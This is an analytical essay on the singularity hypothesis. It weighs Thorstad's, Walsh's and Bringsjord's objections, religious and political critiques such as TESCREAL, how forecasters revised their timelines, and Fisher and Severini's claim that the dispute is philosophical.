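A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad takes his example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. For example, better technology might speed up nine hours of a ten-hour job. If those nine hours run ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours and is 5.3 times faster overall. If they run a hundred times faster, it takes 1.09 hours and is 9.2 times faster overall.

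Even if other steps in AI research sped up, the time it takes to mine materials, build chip factories or generate electricity might still limit progress. Thorstad doesn't think all of these could plausibly become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

If such a bottleneck stops a tenth of the original two-year cycle in Yudkowsky's example from ever getting shorter, the first doubling still takes two years. The next takes 1.1 years, then 0.65, then 0.43, and no doubling ever takes less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Intelligence no longer becomes infinite at year four, but intelligence that doubles every ten weeks grows 32-fold in a year. Thorstad's statement that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion" is therefore too strong. A bottleneck of fixed length turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, which may still be very fast. The slow step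 would have to get longer with each doubling to halt the process, as it might if every generation of AI needed a bigger factory than the last.

Defenders of the singularity accept that bottlenecks could matter. MIRI calculates that an AI thinking a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. It adds that if a breakthrough required a huge new particle accelerator, building it might matter more than the speed of thought.

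Thorstad's argument from physical limits also starts with chips. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat than circuits can safely handle. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. He argues that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these.

Growth in machine intelligence must eventually slow, but the limits could be far above the human level. MIRI quotes Bostrom's estimate that a thinking machine could run at least a million times faster than a human brain without breaking any physical law, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. That leaves plenty of room for the machines Thorstad has in mind, which are only a few orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is more persuasive about the limits of particular technologies. Heat and cost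 made it harder to shrink transistors long before physics ruled out faster computers. Engineers may find a way around such obstacles, but growth can slow while they look for one.

### Has intelligence grown more slowly than computing power?

The best chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and the best of 2022 had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

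The chess result is less damaging than it sounds. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, if a draw counts as half a win. Leads of 800 and 1,200 points mean odds of a hundred to one and a thousand to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially, measured by its odds of beating its original version. Defenders of the singularity can cite these odds as the plausible measure of consistent exponential improvement that Thorstad invites them to name.

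The odds of winning at chess give the singularity's defenders little support. A thousand-to-one favourite isn't obviously a thousand times as intelligent as its opponent, and those odds are weak evidence of the ability to design AI. The answer again depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and neither side has given a good reason for choosing one. Chalmers conceded that his argument would fail on a logarithmic measure, and asked for a measure that fits our intuitions. Thorstad also relies on intuition when he finds a 33-million-fold rise implausible.

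We can avoid the problem by measuring research instead of intelligence. A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of its best AI researcher without making any of them smarter. The commenter on Thorstad's paper thought the strongest arguments for a singularity took this economic form. The commenter wrote that orders of magnitude more intellectual work would matter in practice even if no single machine were orders of magnitude smarter than a person.

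It is unclear how much the extra copies would add. The draft *rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, assumes that the AI research workforce grows in proportion to computing power, adjusted for better software. A critic on the same forum replied that running a second copy is not like hiring a second person, who brings different training and ideas. The co-author argued that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented researcher, could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that keeps hiring must accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots.

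The second Ava is surely useful, and nobody knows whether the millionth would be. But copies don't have to be as good as new colleagues for growth to accelerate. In the chip example, where each doubling took 14% more research than the last, growth would speed up as long as doubling the number of machines raised research output by more than 14%. If AI research gets harder more quickly than chip research did, doubling the machines would have to raise output by more than that.

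The report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts much of both positions. It argues that progress could be slow if each further gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power, but that recursive self-improvement could in principle make growth faster than exponential. It cites Thorstad for the view that *sustained* hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and notes that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve well before the singularity.

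### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Second, the example equates intelligence with the ability to design things, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could replace "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, but then Turing's lead over an average person no longer looks small, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything. These objections remove most of the evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

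Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance one at a time. Some are sensible predictions, but they support only limited gains. Engineers who had emulated a human brain could probably make some quick improvements to it, an AI could learn from the whole Library of Congress, and its owners could buy it more hardware. But humans already have access to that library and have not become superintelligent. Other reasons come close to assuming the conclusion, such as the suggestion that one clever insight into software might suddenly produce superintelligence.

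Some readers who took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously also doubted the growth assumptions. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers would surely have used such easy improvements as soon as they could. Developers of language models have since done this, training them on enormous amounts of text from the start.

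Bostrom's remaining evidence was historical. He said a doubling every 18 months under constant effort roughly matched Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad answers that transistors aren't intelligence and that the effort wasn't constant, because chip research had to grow eighteen-fold. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising.

For chips, that inference is wrong by Thorstad's own definition of recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose eighteen-fold, but doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell about 160,000-fold. The effort needed for one more doubling rose. If a unit of intelligence corresponds to a doubling of transistors, Thorstad is right that recalcitrance has been rising, and if it corresponds to a fixed number of transistors,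 Bostrom is right that it has been falling. We can't determine which from the history of chips, so Bostrom's key assumption and Thorstad's claim that the record points the other way both lack evidence.

### Walsh's other objections

Walsh's 2016 article makes some of the same arguments as Thorstad and some different ones. One of the different ones, adapted from a remark of Vinge's, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so faster hardware alone doesn't bring more intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects Moore's law to produce superintelligence by itself. It is less effective against Chalmers, who starts with minds at or above the human level. He asks us to imagine a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, it would be far beyond us in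 practice, although it would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is one place on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and the history of science suggests that we are less special than we like to think. This is a good objection to the claim that growth must run away as soon as machines pass us. But human researchers set the present pace of AI research, so the pace could change when machines can replace them, whether or not human-level intelligence is otherwise special. Chalmers allows that self-improvement could in principle begin well below the human level.

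Walsh considers it one of the strongest objections that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how you learn tasks. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. By 2016, deep learning had made computers far better at recognizing speech and images, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and humans had made every improvement to the algorithms. The distinction is sound, and Chalmers needs to respect it. The evidence, however, is about AI as it was in 2016. Unlike a program that recognizes speech, a program that writes code can work on its own learning algorithm.

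Walsh's last objection comes from the theory of computation. Faster machines barely help with some problems. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case. So even a superintelligence could not do some things. But humans face the same barriers and have improved AI without overcoming them. The objection counts against an explosion only if designing better AI is one of these problems, and Walsh doesn't show that it is. He also notes that much of AI uses shortcuts to get good answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case.

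### The burden of proof

The first reason in Thorstad's paper is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, which is how likely it seems before we consider the particular evidence for it. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends heavily on the prior probability. Suppose two people learn of a finding that is twenty times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as it is if none is. The person who began by giving the explosion one chance in a thousand should now give it about 2%, while the person who began with one chance in ten should now give it 69%.

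The commenter under *Summary* started from a higher prior. Work by David Roodman (2020) suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, expecting the pattern to continue isn't extraordinary. The commenter admitted that this alone would not imply a singularity in intelligence. World population also gives reason for caution, since its hyperbolic growth ended.

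The right prior also depends on how much growth the hypothesis requires. In the same discussion, another commenter asked why growth would have to be "sustained" when a few days of explosion might be enough. The reply was that acceleration that soon stops resembles population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter answered that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world, however growth continues afterwards. Thorstad's low prior seems reasonable to me for growth that continues through several orders of magnitude, since few things have ever grown like that, but it is harder to justify for the weaker claim that machines will quickly overtake us.

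Two other replies to Thorstad divide the hypothesis in a similar way, and neither restores the arguments he attacked. *Rebooting the singularity* defends both a weak and a strong version, but finds the case for the weak one considerably more forceful and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but holds that self-improvement could still change AI quickly enough to matter for safety.

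Thorstad's argument shows that the strong hypothesis is unsupported, but does not refute it. Chalmers backed his crucial premise with one example, and Bostrom backed his with a hardware trend that can be read either way. To refute the hypothesis, a critic would have to show that the research needed for each improvement in AI grows faster than the machines' capacity to do it, or that some unavoidable step gets longer each time, and none of the five reasons shows either.

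Benthall did use the stronger word, "refuting", in the subtitle "Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument". The paper argues that a machine can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or more quickly, but that its accuracy can't exceed perfection, its hardware limits its speed, and it must get better data from the outside world. These limits are real, but the paper doesn't establish how far present machines are from reaching them, and its last page describes its own case as "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

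## The argument that belief in a singularity is religious

Some critics think that people who expect a singularity never relied on evidence, and that the belief is a religion for people who work with computers. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls it "the Rapture for nerds", and people now usually quote the joke as "the rapture of the nerds". (Many evangelical Christians believe that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture.) The IEEE Spectrum article *Waiting for the Rapture* made the same comparison, and Popular Science called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, though, the novelist Cory Doctorow could not tell whether the belief was technical or spiritual.

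People who call the belief religious may mean that it resembles religious stories about the end of the world, that it meets religious needs, or that its believers ignore contrary evidence. The first two might explain the idea's appeal, but only ignoring evidence would show that believers are not treating the claim scientifically.

The critics can also rely on conviction. First Things (2008), a religious journal, quoted a writer in *IEEE Spectrum* who asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's view that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." The writer then complained of specious reasoning, an objection that is stronger if someone identifies the faulty step.

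### The resemblance to an apocalypse

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the modern books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget and die, but technology will soon free them to live forever as software. Powerful computers may also bring back the dead by simulating them. Geraci and Robinson's definition of "Apocalyptic AI" begins with a dualistic universe, divided in this case between the mind, which is valuable, and the body, which holds it back.

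The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) chose a more recent comparison, Hal Lindsey, whose bestsellers told American Christians that the end times were near.

These critics can quote Kurzweil himself. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that intelligence will spread from Earth until the "dumb" matter of the universe has become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he calls the destiny of the universe. When the makers of the documentary *Transcendent Man* asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." This is teleology, the idea that events are heading towards a purpose. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns cannot support that idea, because even a perfectly regular trend in computing would not show that the universe has a goal.

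Some writers trace this cosmic story to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point", where they would unite with God. The physicist Frank Tipler later used the same name for a final state of the universe in which computers resurrect the dead, and Catholic World Report's *Deus ex Machina, Part 2* connects the idea to further theories of a universe that produces mind. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" for the project of improving human beings through technology, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book, which makes some influence on transhumanism plausible. This connection does much less to explain Good's argument, which requires only that machines can design better machines.

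Many versions of the singularity have no cosmic purpose. IEEE Spectrum acknowledged that some "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". Chalmers allows for disasters, shortages or a decision to stop, so he does not treat the outcome as destiny. Vinge thought the event might end the human era, and he did not promise that anyone would be saved.

Critics can reply that religions predict catastrophes too. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes AI in parts of Silicon Valley as a vision of both salvation and extinction. But if paradise and extinction both count as religious, so will almost any forecast of a very large change. Some astronomers also distrusted the big bang theory, partly because it resembled a religious story and one of its originators, Georges Lemaître, was a Catholic priest. They had to concede when radio astronomers detected the radiation left over from the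 early universe.

Geraci wants people to notice the resemblance because these stories influence public debate and research funding whether or not their predictions are accurate. He does not claim that it refutes anything. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese religion made it easier to welcome robots without any story about the end of the world. This is good evidence that religion influences what people expect machines to mean, though religion presumably doesn't affect how fast a machine could improve itself.

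### The promise of immortality

In an essay for the volume that Eden co-edited, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the religious needs behind belief in a singularity. She criticized "technological supernaturalism", the belief that future machines will make people immortal by running their minds as software. In this belief, a pattern of information replaces the soul and a computer replaces heaven. Proudfoot explained its appeal with terror management theory, a psychological theory which holds that people cling to beliefs promising some kind of survival because they know they will die.

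Proudfoot also argued that the promise may fail even if the technology works. Believers hold that a person is a pattern, so a computer running the same pattern would be the same person. Suppose a machine scans Anna's brain and starts two copies. If both were Anna, they would be one person, but they go on to lead separate lives. They have equal claims to be her, so it seems neither is. Starting only one copy doesn't solve the problem, because it has no better claim to be Anna than a second copy the machine could have made.

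One answer, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that identity is not what matters, and that having such a copy live on is about as good as ordinary survival. Francis Heylighen, whose reply appeared with Proudfoot's essay, agreed with her about the religious parallels and thought the technological belief came directly from the religious one. But he called arguments like the one about copies "analytic nitpicking", on the grounds that scientists have no use for distinctions that make no practical difference. This dismissal is too quick, because whether the copy will be them makes a considerable practical difference to someone deciding whether to let a scanner destroy their brain.

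If Proudfoot is right, her argument casts doubt on Kurzweil's hope of living forever as software, but not on an intelligence explosion, because machines could improve themselves whether or not people can become software. Proudfoot said in a note that her argument doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion. The fear of death also doesn't count against a belief it makes attractive, since the same fear draws people to medicine, much of which works.

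The philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported some of these ideas, extends the charge to the whole transhumanist movement. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes transhumanism as a "secular religion" that twentieth-century atheists invented to replace the meaning and hope they had lost. Its followers intend to build heaven themselves, as well as God in the form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any kind of intellectual work.

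In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. By such a broad definition, many charities and political parties would be religions too. Brennan also objects that Torres treats separate beliefs as a package, when plenty of people worry about advanced AI without wanting to become immortal or settle the galaxy.

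### Prophecy and power

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the charge political in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement and keeps many of its prejudices. They also argue that companies concentrate power while using talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, highlights a more technical objection to building a system whose uses are "undefined".

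These are reasons to watch the companies closely, but a forecast's bad origins don't make it false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers who despise his politics still use them. Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, mainly disagree about facts. Anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

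In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, makes a broader political criticism. He describes technology executives as prophets who warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the machine that might cause it. He argues that the warnings make the executives look indispensable and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. He says that early theorists' work on superintelligence read like "medieval theology", intricate but cut off from real AI systems, though he grants that they clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

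O'Sullivan mainly argues that the industry makes AGI seem inevitable. Executives say that AGI is coming, so investors fund it, researchers join the companies and governments put off regulation, all of which makes AGI more likely. He is right that this is a human choice, and that the people making it stand to gain. But this partly undermines his argument against the forecast, because belief in AGI, unlike belief in the Rapture, can help bring about what it predicts by paying for data centres. Whether the data centres will produce a runaway rise in intelligence depends on how research responds to the money, which O'Sullivan does not examine. He says that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether AGI arrives.

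He makes one historical error in saying that von Neumann predicted machines that would improve their own design. The conversation Ulam recalled was about the accelerating progress of technology in general. The error makes the belief look more like a single doctrine handed down from a founder than it was.

### Churches and theologians in 2025 and 2026

Religious leaders have mostly been concerned with idolatry and pride. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warned against putting a human creation in God's place. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes how the Church continued this criticism that year, first in a long critique of transhumanism by the International Theological Commission and then in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. The pope rejected the vision of an "enhanced and almost disembodied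 humanity".

Patheos' *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), by a scholar of religion, is less concerned with AI rebelling than with humans treating "the work of their hands as divine". The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warned of a revived urge "to play God" and said AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. Even if he is right about consciousness, an AI could still design a better AI. The other statements are about what people should worship or become, so they could all be right whether or not a singularity is coming.

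Some religious people fit the forecast into their own beliefs. Replying to an article that had made a similar point, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon argued in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, recently preached that "AI wants to be God" and placed it in the end times of the Book of Revelation. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) reports that Hutchinson finds that the more people predict doom, the more his listeners conclude that he and the Bible must have been right. In his church, forecasts about AI lend support to the religious prophecy, which is the reverse of what the joke about nerds suggests.

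### Do believers have only faith to go on?

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors make the most direct attempt to show that believers lack evidence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011) summarizes the essay that the Bringsjords published with Paul Bello in the same volume as Proudfoot's. Fideism is the view that one may believe something without evidence, or even against it. Their argument is as follows.

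1. Some claims are "weighty and unseen": they imply that something profound exists or will happen, and nobody has yet observed it. The claim that the singularity will come within a century is one of these.
2. There are only three possible bases for believing such a claim. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, empiricists require direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists require neither.
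3. The abstract arguments for the singularity fail, so belief in it has no rationalist basis.
4. Nobody has perceived the singularity, and what we do perceive counts against it. A "sharp toddler", they wrote in 2011, puts to shame any machine that tries to use language.
5. Believers are therefore fideists. That may be acceptable in religion, but it has no place in science or engineering.

The published essay adds that the singularity may still come. The charge is against the believers' reasons.

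To support the third step, the essay challenges Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist. An ordinary computer is, in theory, a Turing machine, which carries out steps one at a time. Mathematicians have also defined an infinite-time Turing machine, which can complete infinitely many steps and then continue. If human minds worked like that and AI did not, AI could never reach the human level. Mathematics does not rule this out, so Chalmers's premise is not certain.

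Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity whose reply appeared with the essay, said there is no good reason to think brains have such powers and that decades of cognitive science suggest otherwise. This is a sound answer to whether human-level AI is likely, but Bringsjord and his co-authors were asking whether it is certain. They are right that it isn't, though Chalmers had already admitted he had no conclusive argument for superintelligence.

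The weak point is the second step's list of permitted grounds for belief. A geologist who expects a large earthquake in California within a century has neither deduced it nor perceived it. The expectation comes from past earthquakes and the movement of the ground, and nobody calls it faith. If the standard were certainty, the geologist would be a fideist. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow a moderate rationalism, which asks only for an "evident" argument, and the geologist could probably meet that standard. But under that standard, showing that Chalmers's premise is uncertain is not enough, since the geologist's premises are uncertain too. The critics must show that human-level AI is unlikely or that the later steps of his argument fail.

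Vinge replied in the same volume that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Science combines reasoning with experiments, but engineers can seldom run a decisive experiment on the future, so planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Vinge didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, because entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less. That seems right about entrepreneurs, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe them.

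The observations in the fourth step have become outdated since 2011. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and toddlers no longer outperform them. The published essay also proposed a milestone: a machine that could write a program from a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought that the computers of 2012 could probably do this about as well as people, and language models now do it routinely. If falling short of a toddler was evidence against the singularity, these achievements must be evidence for it. Both are weak evidence, because talking and writing short programs are a long way from runaway growth.

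### Who changed their minds?

In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky praised Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, as a kind of "Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". Praising the rule doesn't show that someone follows it, but believers who respond to evidence should revise their forecasts as events unfold, and some do this much better than others.

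Kurzweil does rather badly. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, and he graded his own earlier predictions far more generously than outside judges did. But he has not postponed the date, which was 30 years away when he set it and is now about three. Unlike most prophecies, his prediction can also be tested, because in 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation.

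O'Sullivan makes the opposite complaint about other forecasters, that they have put human-level AI a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century. Moving the date looks evasive, but an honest forecaster can end up doing it too. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then about one half, and if it hasn't arrived a year later, the forecaster should again say 20 years. After 60 years, however, the 3.4% looks doubtful, because at that rate there was a seven in eight chance that human-level AI would have arrived by then. So forecasters who kept saying "twenty years" for decades were ignoring some evidence that the yearly chance was lower than they thought.

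Other believers have revised their views. Yudkowsky once expected a superintelligence to be moral automatically and wanted to build one as soon as possible. In the early 2000s he decided he had been wrong, and he now thinks such a machine would probably kill everyone. He was responding to arguments more than observations, but few religious leaders have come to see their promised saviour as a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo changed his forecast in response to observations. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. In November 2025, seven months after publishing it, he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030.

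Sceptics have a mixed record too. Vinge complained in his reply to Bringsjord and his co-authors that people call each milestone trivial once a machine has reached it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When the chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996, he concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. His revision was justified in Deep Blue's case, because the machine could only play chess. Hofstadter also spent years dismissing Kurzweil's timetable. In 2023, after trying the new language models, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse human beings. The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, cut his estimate of the time until AI surpasses people from 30–50 years to 5–20, but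 said he had little confidence in the new figure.

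## The argument that the dispute is philosophical

Hinton has also said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in temperament, not on technical points, and that his own fears come from being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini, who repeat the remark, make a similar claim about the more basic question of whether AI will transform society at all, for better or worse. They think people disagree on this because they hold different beliefs about history and how technology changes, and that knowing how AI works does little to settle it. If they are right, better measurements will not end the dispute, and computer scientists have no more authority in it than historians do.

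### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics. Transformationalists expect artificial general intelligence before long and think it will change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists regard this as inevitable. Vinge was already sure of the singularity in 1983, when he thought the technical process behind it was unpredictable but "not important". Fisher and Severini put Kurzweil, Altman and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in the strong group. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, call the change likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible.

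Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the forecast of a singularity. Modis, for example, fits a different curve to the same history. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of historicism, Karl Popper's name for the belief that history follows predictable laws, and then proposed a better model of history. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. This division places Modis closer in method to Kurzweil than to Acemoglu, which seems right.

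Fisher and Severini also suspect that the weak transformationalists get their confidence from the strong ones. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts. In the more recent survey, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, so people who already believed in the singularity may have been overrepresented. The worry is reasonable, but any such bias probably had little effect on the dates. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who instead approached authors from two large machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI within 40 years, and the corresponding date in the survey Bostrom used was 2050.

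Fisher and Severini identify three questions behind the two camps' disagreement. They argue that everyone in the dispute must answer these questions, openly or not, and that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". The first is whether anyone can build an intelligence that isn't biological, and whether we would know if they had. The second is over what span of time people should study and predict technology. The third is whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

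### How much can evidence settle?

The first question combines the question of whether a machine could have a mind with the question of whether it could design better machines. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that merely running a program cannot give a machine a mind. But an intelligence explosion requires only that machines can design better machines. A better training algorithm works whether or not the program that wrote it understood it.

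Chalmers gave a related reply to commentators who thought his argument had left out understanding, the body or culture. Anyone who thinks intelligence is really understanding, he said, can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" in each step, and the argument still works. If intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can supply those too. Some of the doubts that Fisher and Severini list under this heading are also predictions about performance. Acemoglu argued, for example, that AI which learns from human behaviour will not do better than humans. If such an AI did do better, he would be wrong however intelligence is defined.

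The second question is about method. Kurzweil starts his trend at the Big Bang, while Acemoglu looks ten years ahead. Fisher and Severini describe work on the whole of history as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its practitioners have no agreed way to test one another's results. That fairly describes the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis. But people can check how far ahead forecasts are reliable by scoring old ones, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's. And Good's argument doesn't depend on a long historical trend, so someone can accept it without taking a view on Kurzweil's.

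For the third question, Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. In their account, bottlenecks are problems that hold up other advances, and innovations remove them. In the Stagnation world, bottlenecks grow faster than innovations. In the Steady-state world, they grow at the same rate. In the Singularity world, bottlenecks still become more numerous and harder, but each innovation makes later ones easier, so innovations grow faster than bottlenecks.

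They give no numbers, so suppose that every innovation improves technology by 10% and that the first takes a year.

- If each innovation takes 10% longer than the one before, technology roughly triples in 20 years. Its growth is linear.
- If each takes exactly a year, technology improves almost sevenfold in 20 years. Its growth is exponential.
- If each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many innovations fit into the first ten years. Growth is hyperbolic.

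Exponential growth therefore belongs in the Steady-state world. Fisher and Severini associate it with the Singularity world and say that transformationalists must show technology will keep growing exponentially, which understates what an intelligence explosion requires.

The example also makes the third question look much less philosophical, because people can measure how long successive advances take and how much research goes into them. Fisher and Severini use such measurements themselves, citing economists who trace part of the slowdown in productivity growth to a few lagging industries that hold back the rest. They also cite Bloom and his colleagues' estimate that overall research productivity halves about every 13 years, and say that transformationalists would expect it to double.

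Transformationalists need not expect that, because growth can accelerate while research productivity falls if research effort rises fast enough, as in the chip example. With productivity halving every 13 years, research effort must grow by about 5.5% a year to keep growth constant. A population of human researchers can't grow much faster than that for long. Machine researchers might, although faster discovery would also use up the easy discoveries sooner. So the estimate is good evidence against a singularity that relies on human researchers, but much weaker evidence against one that relies on machines.

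Fisher and Severini could answer that past measurements don't prove what will happen next, and they do allow for the worlds to alternate. But past measurements don't prove what next year's inflation will be either, and hardly anyone calls that a philosophical question. Their conclusion that the debate "cannot simply be reduced to questions of empirics" is correct, and more careful than their list of questions.

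They also think transformationalists carry a heavy burden, because transformationalism needs favourable answers to all three questions. Strong transformationalists are certain of all three, which takes something closer to faith in technology than to science. Weak transformationalists have a lighter burden. Someone who gives each favourable answer a 60% chance, and treats the three as independent, should give all three together a chance of about 22%. Most governments would prepare for a flood with that chance of happening, even though it is too low for a confident prediction.

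### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

Fisher and Severini accept that the singularity is a meaningful idea. Other critics reject the concept itself. One of their arguments is a trilemma in which the word "singularity" must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all, and each option is meant to be unattractive to believers.

The critics object to the literal sense of "singularity" on the familiar ground that nothing in nature becomes infinite. They give the example of a simple formula for water going down a drain, in which the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. At the centre, the formula gives an infinite speed. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the formula must leave something out, and the same would be true of any formula that predicted infinite technology.

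The drain example supports believers in the singularity more than it first appears to. The water does speed up as it approaches the hole, and it can sweep away an insect even though its speed stays finite. Critics reply that believers can't give up the infinity and still use "singularity" literally, but believers can accept that the word is a metaphor without losing much.

In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a drastic change caused by accelerating technology. Against this version, the critics repeat Modis's objection that an S-curve fits the same data. Even the same fitted curve can be read both ways. The formula that best fits Kurzweil's milestones becomes infinite in 2029, but Andrey Korotayev, who studies very long-run history, takes such dates to mark the point where acceleration stops. If two curves fit equally well, however, that shows only that the claim of a coming singularity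 is unsupported, not that it is false.

If the word "singularity" has no meaning, nobody can meaningfully say that a singularity is likely or that we should prepare for one. The critics may fall back on this objection, but they can't combine it with the previous one, because data can't fit a meaningless statement well or badly.

The critics conclude that we should stop using the concept. Little would be lost, since they agree that machines might surpass human intelligence, and we would still want to know how fast that could happen. One reason to retire the word is that Hanson applies it to the Industrial Revolution and Altman to a period in which daily life can feel normal.

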